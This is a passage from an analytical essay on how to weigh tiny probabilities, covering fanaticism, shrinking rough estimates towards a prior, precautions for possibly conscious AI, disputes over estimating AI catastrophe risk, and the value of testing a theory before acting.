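Tail discounting can also make a choice depend on events that have nothing to do with it. Suppose option A has a 0.9 in a million chance of saving a billion people, and option B has a 0.2 in a million chance of saving one person, in different circumstances. The rule ignores both chances except to break the tie, so it picks A. Suppose also that one person on a distant planet will survive in exactly the circumstances where A would work, whatever anyone on Earth does. If we count that person, A leads to a billion and one survivors with a probability of 0.9 in a million, which the rule still ignores. B leads to one survivor with a probability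 of 1.1 in a million, which the rule counts, so it now picks B even though neither option has changed.

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that always rejecting long shots has worse implications than accepting them. A rule that always rejects them must turn down attractive trade-offs, and its advice may depend on remote events, even ones in ancient Egypt. Harris, summarising the argument, gives the example of a donor choosing between mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, and a project to simulate human brains, which is probably physically impossible. Wilkinson's view favours the simulation project if its expected value is high enough.

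Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for discounting small probabilities either still recommends some absurd long shots or produces circular preferences. But Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, judges the debate inconclusive, because some of the principles that seem to support taking long shots contradict one another when an option has infinitely many possible outcomes.

### Pulling a weak estimate towards a prior

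Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to taking rough estimates of how much good an action does at face value. He wanted donors to pull each estimate towards a prior, meaning what they would have expected before they saw it. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) illustrates this with a website that ranks beers. The site treats every beer as if it already had ten average reviews, with a score of 3.66 out of 5. One five-star review therefore lifts a new beer only to about 3.8, while a hundred would lift it to about 4.9.

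Suppose that the value of most actions is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. If both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule weights each by its precision, and the best estimate is:

X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 2 then gives a best estimate of 0.4, a claim of 10 gives about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 gives about 0.001, so the mugger weakens his case by promising more. Better evidence raises the estimate a lot. If a claim of 1,000 has an error of only 10, the best estimate is almost 10.

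The result depends heavily on the prior. GiveWell admits that a prior is hard to justify formally, and that the beer rankings changed dramatically when the website weakened its prior. A bell-curve prior also makes very large values almost impossible from the start, so part of the answer to the mugger comes from the choice of curve. Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations, and Russell asks how far this advice would protect him.

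Analysts also risk discounting a minority theory twice for the same doubt. An analyst who gives a theory a credence of 0.5% has usually already accounted for the weak evidence, so reducing the expected harm again for that reason would make it too small.

### From muggings to insurance

Most of these difficulties disappear at credences between 0.1% and 5%. Even 0.1% is ten times Buffon's limit, the highest of the three. People regularly insure against risks of this size. If a house has a 0.5% chance of burning down this year and would cost £300,000 to rebuild, the expected loss is £1,500. A policy that costs rather more can still be sensible, because the loss would ruin the owner. Kokotajlo (2018) points out in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that rules strict enough to exclude work on long-term risks tend to exclude seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors too.

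Karnofsky's method can still reverse a decision at these credences. Suppose we estimate that a precaution has a net benefit of 4, with an error of 3, but similar precautions have typically had a net loss of 1, give or take 1. The combined estimate is a net loss of 0.5. This is a legitimate reason to hesitate if the record of similar precautions is real.

Even when a theory has a respectable chance of being true, the chance that acting on it will make a difference can be tiny. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) gives more realistic figures. According to an online summary, giving $10,000 to AI safety might reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, and giving $1 billion might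 reduce it by 1 in 100,000. Buffon would ignore both probabilities, Condorcet would ignore only the smaller one, and Monton would count both.

Kosonen argues that people should consider what they can achieve together. Imagine 100,000 interceptors that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping an asteroid. Each operator could dismiss their own chance as negligible, yet if all of them fire, the chance of stopping it is over 99%. A reader of the summary objected that an individual can't choose what everyone else does. A government or a large AI company has less reason to ignore small chances, because its policy covers many actions and it can count their combined effect.

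### Precautions for AI that might be conscious

AI systems that might be conscious are a good test case for these ideas. Some precautions against mistreating them have little downside, such as letting a model end an abusive conversation, which Anthropic has tried. Others could do great harm, such as giving AI systems rights that forbid the monitoring needed to catch dangerous ones.

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* that people should give some moral consideration to any system with at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious, given the evidence. This means taking its possible interests into account, which is much less than treating it as a person.

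In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes a test that doesn't require a numerical probability. Sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure, must be a realistic possibility for a system on at least one view within the range of reasonable scientific disagreement. The evidence must also be rich enough to suggest what could harm the system and how to prevent it. If a system meets both conditions, Birch thinks people should consider precautions in proportion to the risk, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens to help judge what is proportionate.

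Orch OR would hardly change how either approach treats ordinary AI. An analyst who starts from the Digital Consciousness Model's 8% for language models would have to be almost 99% confident in Orch OR to put them below Sebo and Long's threshold. Under Birch's test, a theory on which computers can't be conscious doesn't disqualify them as long as another reasonable theory says they could be.

Quantum hardware, by contrast, could deserve moral consideration under Sebo and Long's rule. If an analyst gives Orch OR a 1% credence, and a particular machine has a 10% chance of producing the kind of collapse the theory requires, the machine has a 0.1% chance of being conscious, which meets their threshold. Under Birch's approach, the answer would depend on whether Orch OR falls within reasonable disagreement. The theory makes testable claims and has some experimental support, but nobody has observed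 the superpositions it requires, so a panel could decide either way.

A theory that implies present AI is conscious can have a large effect under Sebo and Long's threshold, since a credence of 0.1% in the theory is enough to meet it. The Digital Consciousness Model's estimate for the 1960s chatbot ELIZA is 0.6%, which, taken literally, would also qualify. But that estimate depends on the model's starting probability of one in six. Starting from 1% lowers ELIZA to about 0.03%, so only the language models of 2024 still qualify, and starting from 0.1% excludes them too.

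Birch's test would exclude a theory with no serious evidence behind it, however sure its inventor was. It also gives little weight to a model's claims about its feelings, because a system trained on human writing will imitate the way people describe theirs. Global workspace theory is clearly within the range of reasonable disagreement. If researchers found convincing evidence of a workspace in a current model, Birch's approach would require analysts to take seriously the possibility that the model is conscious, even if they thought the theory was very unlikely.

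Sebo and Long's rule depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. Birch's depends on someone deciding which disagreements are reasonable, and a panel of geologists in 1930 might well have left out continental drift. The cost of the precaution can matter more than either test. If a precaution fully prevents a harm, it is worth taking when the probability that the theory is true is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the size of the harm. A precaution that costs $1 and prevents a harm valued at $1,000 breaks even at 0.1%, which is also Sebo and Long's threshold. One that costs $100 and prevents the same harm breaks even at 10%. A single threshold is therefore reasonable for deciding which systems to think about, but each precaution needs its own calculation.

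### Refusing to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no one can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike from smaller strikes and known physics. AI catastrophe has no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the published figures guesses.

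They don't think forecasters' track records solve this problem, because Brier scores barely penalise a forecaster for exaggerating tiny probabilities. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to expose someone who never gives a figure below 1% but is otherwise perfect. They also think a government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so with more than a guess. They recommend policies that work under a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

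Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of AI risk estimates is strongest for very small probabilities, where a careless estimate of 1% could be thousands of times too high. But a reader replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, so policies should work well in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a confident claim about something they think nobody can estimate.

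A company that refuses to estimate a theory's probability still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the theory, if true, implies a harm 1,000 times as large as the burden of preventing it. A company that skips the precaution is acting as if its credence in the theory were below 0.1%. Delaying the decision is also a choice to go without the precaution in the meantime.

The company may not need an exact figure, however. It can use imprecise probabilities, which represent what someone knows as a range. If every reasonable credence is between 0.2% and 5%, the precaution is worth taking at any point in the range. If the range is 0.01% to 1%, the expected harm could be anything from 0.1 to 10, and the company needs another rule. It could follow a cautious rule and take the precaution because the top of the range justifies it, or follow a permissive rule and wait until the bottom does too.

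In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes a different way to express ignorance. The example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden and three visible, one of which has a star. Only one side definitely has a star, so the "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of visible sides with a star, but that would hide the fact that half the die is unseen.

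Lohn divides each expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who gives a probability of 25% might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't, with no ignorance. Another expert who gives the same probability might have a split of 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, because the certainty of catastrophe is still a quarter of the total certainty. The first expert has a lot of evidence and the second has almost none, which is useful for a government to know before it acts.

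The method works better for describing ignorance than for deciding what to do. Lohn combines the views of two experts who assign 15% and 20% of their belief to catastrophe. Their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% if they assign the rest to ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if they assign it to there being no catastrophe. A policymaker must also choose whether to act on belief or plausibility, which can lead to opposite decisions. Lohn accepts that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that encourage more aggressive policy.

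### The humble cosmologist

Averaging over a very wide range of probabilities can also produce a surprisingly large number. In *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, a journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will switch it off. The cosmologist says he doesn't know, but when the journalist insists, he spreads his credence evenly over 100 powers of ten. He gives a 1% chance that the risk is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%.

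His median estimate is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the average is about 0.43%, which the newspaper reports as his prediction of a 1 in 230 chance of doom. About nine-tenths of that average comes from the 1% of his credence that he gives to the highest probabilities.

An unlikely model can also dominate an average estimate of AI risk. In titotal's example, someone gives 5% credence to a model in which catastrophe is almost certain, 70% to one with a 1% risk, and 25% to one with a risk of one in a trillion. The average is 5.7%, and five of those percentage points come from the first model. titotal worries that averaging favors ideas that are hard to disprove. If a device would remove the simulation risk but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe, the cosmologist should switch it on by his own numbers, which titotal thinks would be crazy.

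Several readers defended the average and blamed the cosmologist's numbers. He had arbitrarily chosen 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as the lowest possible risk. If he had spread his credence over 1,000 powers of ten, the average would have fallen to about 1 in 2,300. The two ranges are equally arbitrary, yet their averages differ by a factor of ten, so neither is a neutral description of ignorance. He also probably didn't believe there was a 1% chance that the risk was above 10%, as his numbers implied.

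An alarming model should dominate a credence-weighted average if its credence is justified, just as the possibility of a fire accounts for the whole value of fire insurance. But people often say "1%" when they mean only that they can't rule something out. Since nearly all of the average can depend on that 1%, an analyst should check the most alarming model first and ask what mechanism and evidence justify its credence.

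Another reader thought the newspaper should have reported a 1% chance that the world is in serious danger. A 1 in 230 risk sounds like a reason to start defending against a shutdown, while a 1% chance of serious danger sounds more like a reason to check whether the 1% is justified.

### When to find out first

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and fully prevents $1,000 of damage, which happens only if a theory to which we assign a 0.5% probability is true. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.005 × $1,000, or $5. The precaution costs less than that, so taking it is right, even though it has a 99.5% chance of being unnecessary.

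Suppose a test could settle whether the theory is true before the company has to decide. The company would then pay 1 for the precaution only if the theory proved true, which has a 0.5% chance. This reduces the expected cost of the precaution from 1 to 0.005, so the test is worth up to 0.995. If the test costs 0.2, the total expected cost of testing first is 0.205, which is lower than that of either taking the precaution immediately or dismissing the theory.

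The value of the test depends on the credence:

| Credence in the theory | Expected harm without the precaution | Best choice without a test | Most that a perfect test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01 | Skip the precaution | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | Skip the precaution | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | Either | 0.999 |
| 0.5% | 5 | Take the precaution | 0.995 |
| 5% | 50 | Take the precaution | 0.95 |
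| 50% | 500 | Take the precaution | 0.5 |

Testing the theory is most valuable at the break-even credence, where the decision is hardest. Far below that point, the theory is so unlikely that neither a cheap precaution nor much research is worthwhile. Far above it, the test will probably only confirm that the precaution was necessary. Research therefore makes sense for the company whose credences range from 0.01% to 1%, since the break-even point is within that range.

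Real tests are imperfect, and even a fairly good one can be worthless. For example, a test might give a positive result 80% of the time if the theory is true and 5% if it is false. A negative result would lower the 0.5% credence to about 0.106%, still just above the break-even point. The company would take the precaution whatever the result, so it shouldn't pay anything for the test. If the test instead detected a true theory 95% of the time, with the same false positive rate, a negative result would lower the credence to about 0.03%. The company could then skip the precaution, so the test would be worth about 0.7.

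Timing matters just as much. Suppose the harm and the cost of the precaution are spread evenly over ten years, and a perfect test takes two years. If the company waits for the result without taking the precaution, the harm alone has an expected cost of 1, which cancels the benefit of testing. If it takes the precaution for those two years and then acts on the result, the total expected cost is 0.204. When a precaution is cheap and easy to reverse, it is often best to take it now while paying for the research.

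An expensive or irreversible precaution strengthens the case for research. If the precaution in the original example cost 100 instead of 1, the company should skip it at a credence of 0.5%, because the expected harm is only 5. A perfect test would still be worth up to 4.5, since it would have a 0.5% chance of saving the company 900. Permanent legal rights for AI systems might be a precaution of this kind, because they would be harmful to grant by mistake and hard to withdraw.

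A test can also inform many decisions at once. If 100 companies face the original choice, a perfect test is worth up to 99.5 to them together but less than 1 to each. A test that costs 20 would be well worth buying for the group, but no single company would pay for it, so a government or a charity may have to.
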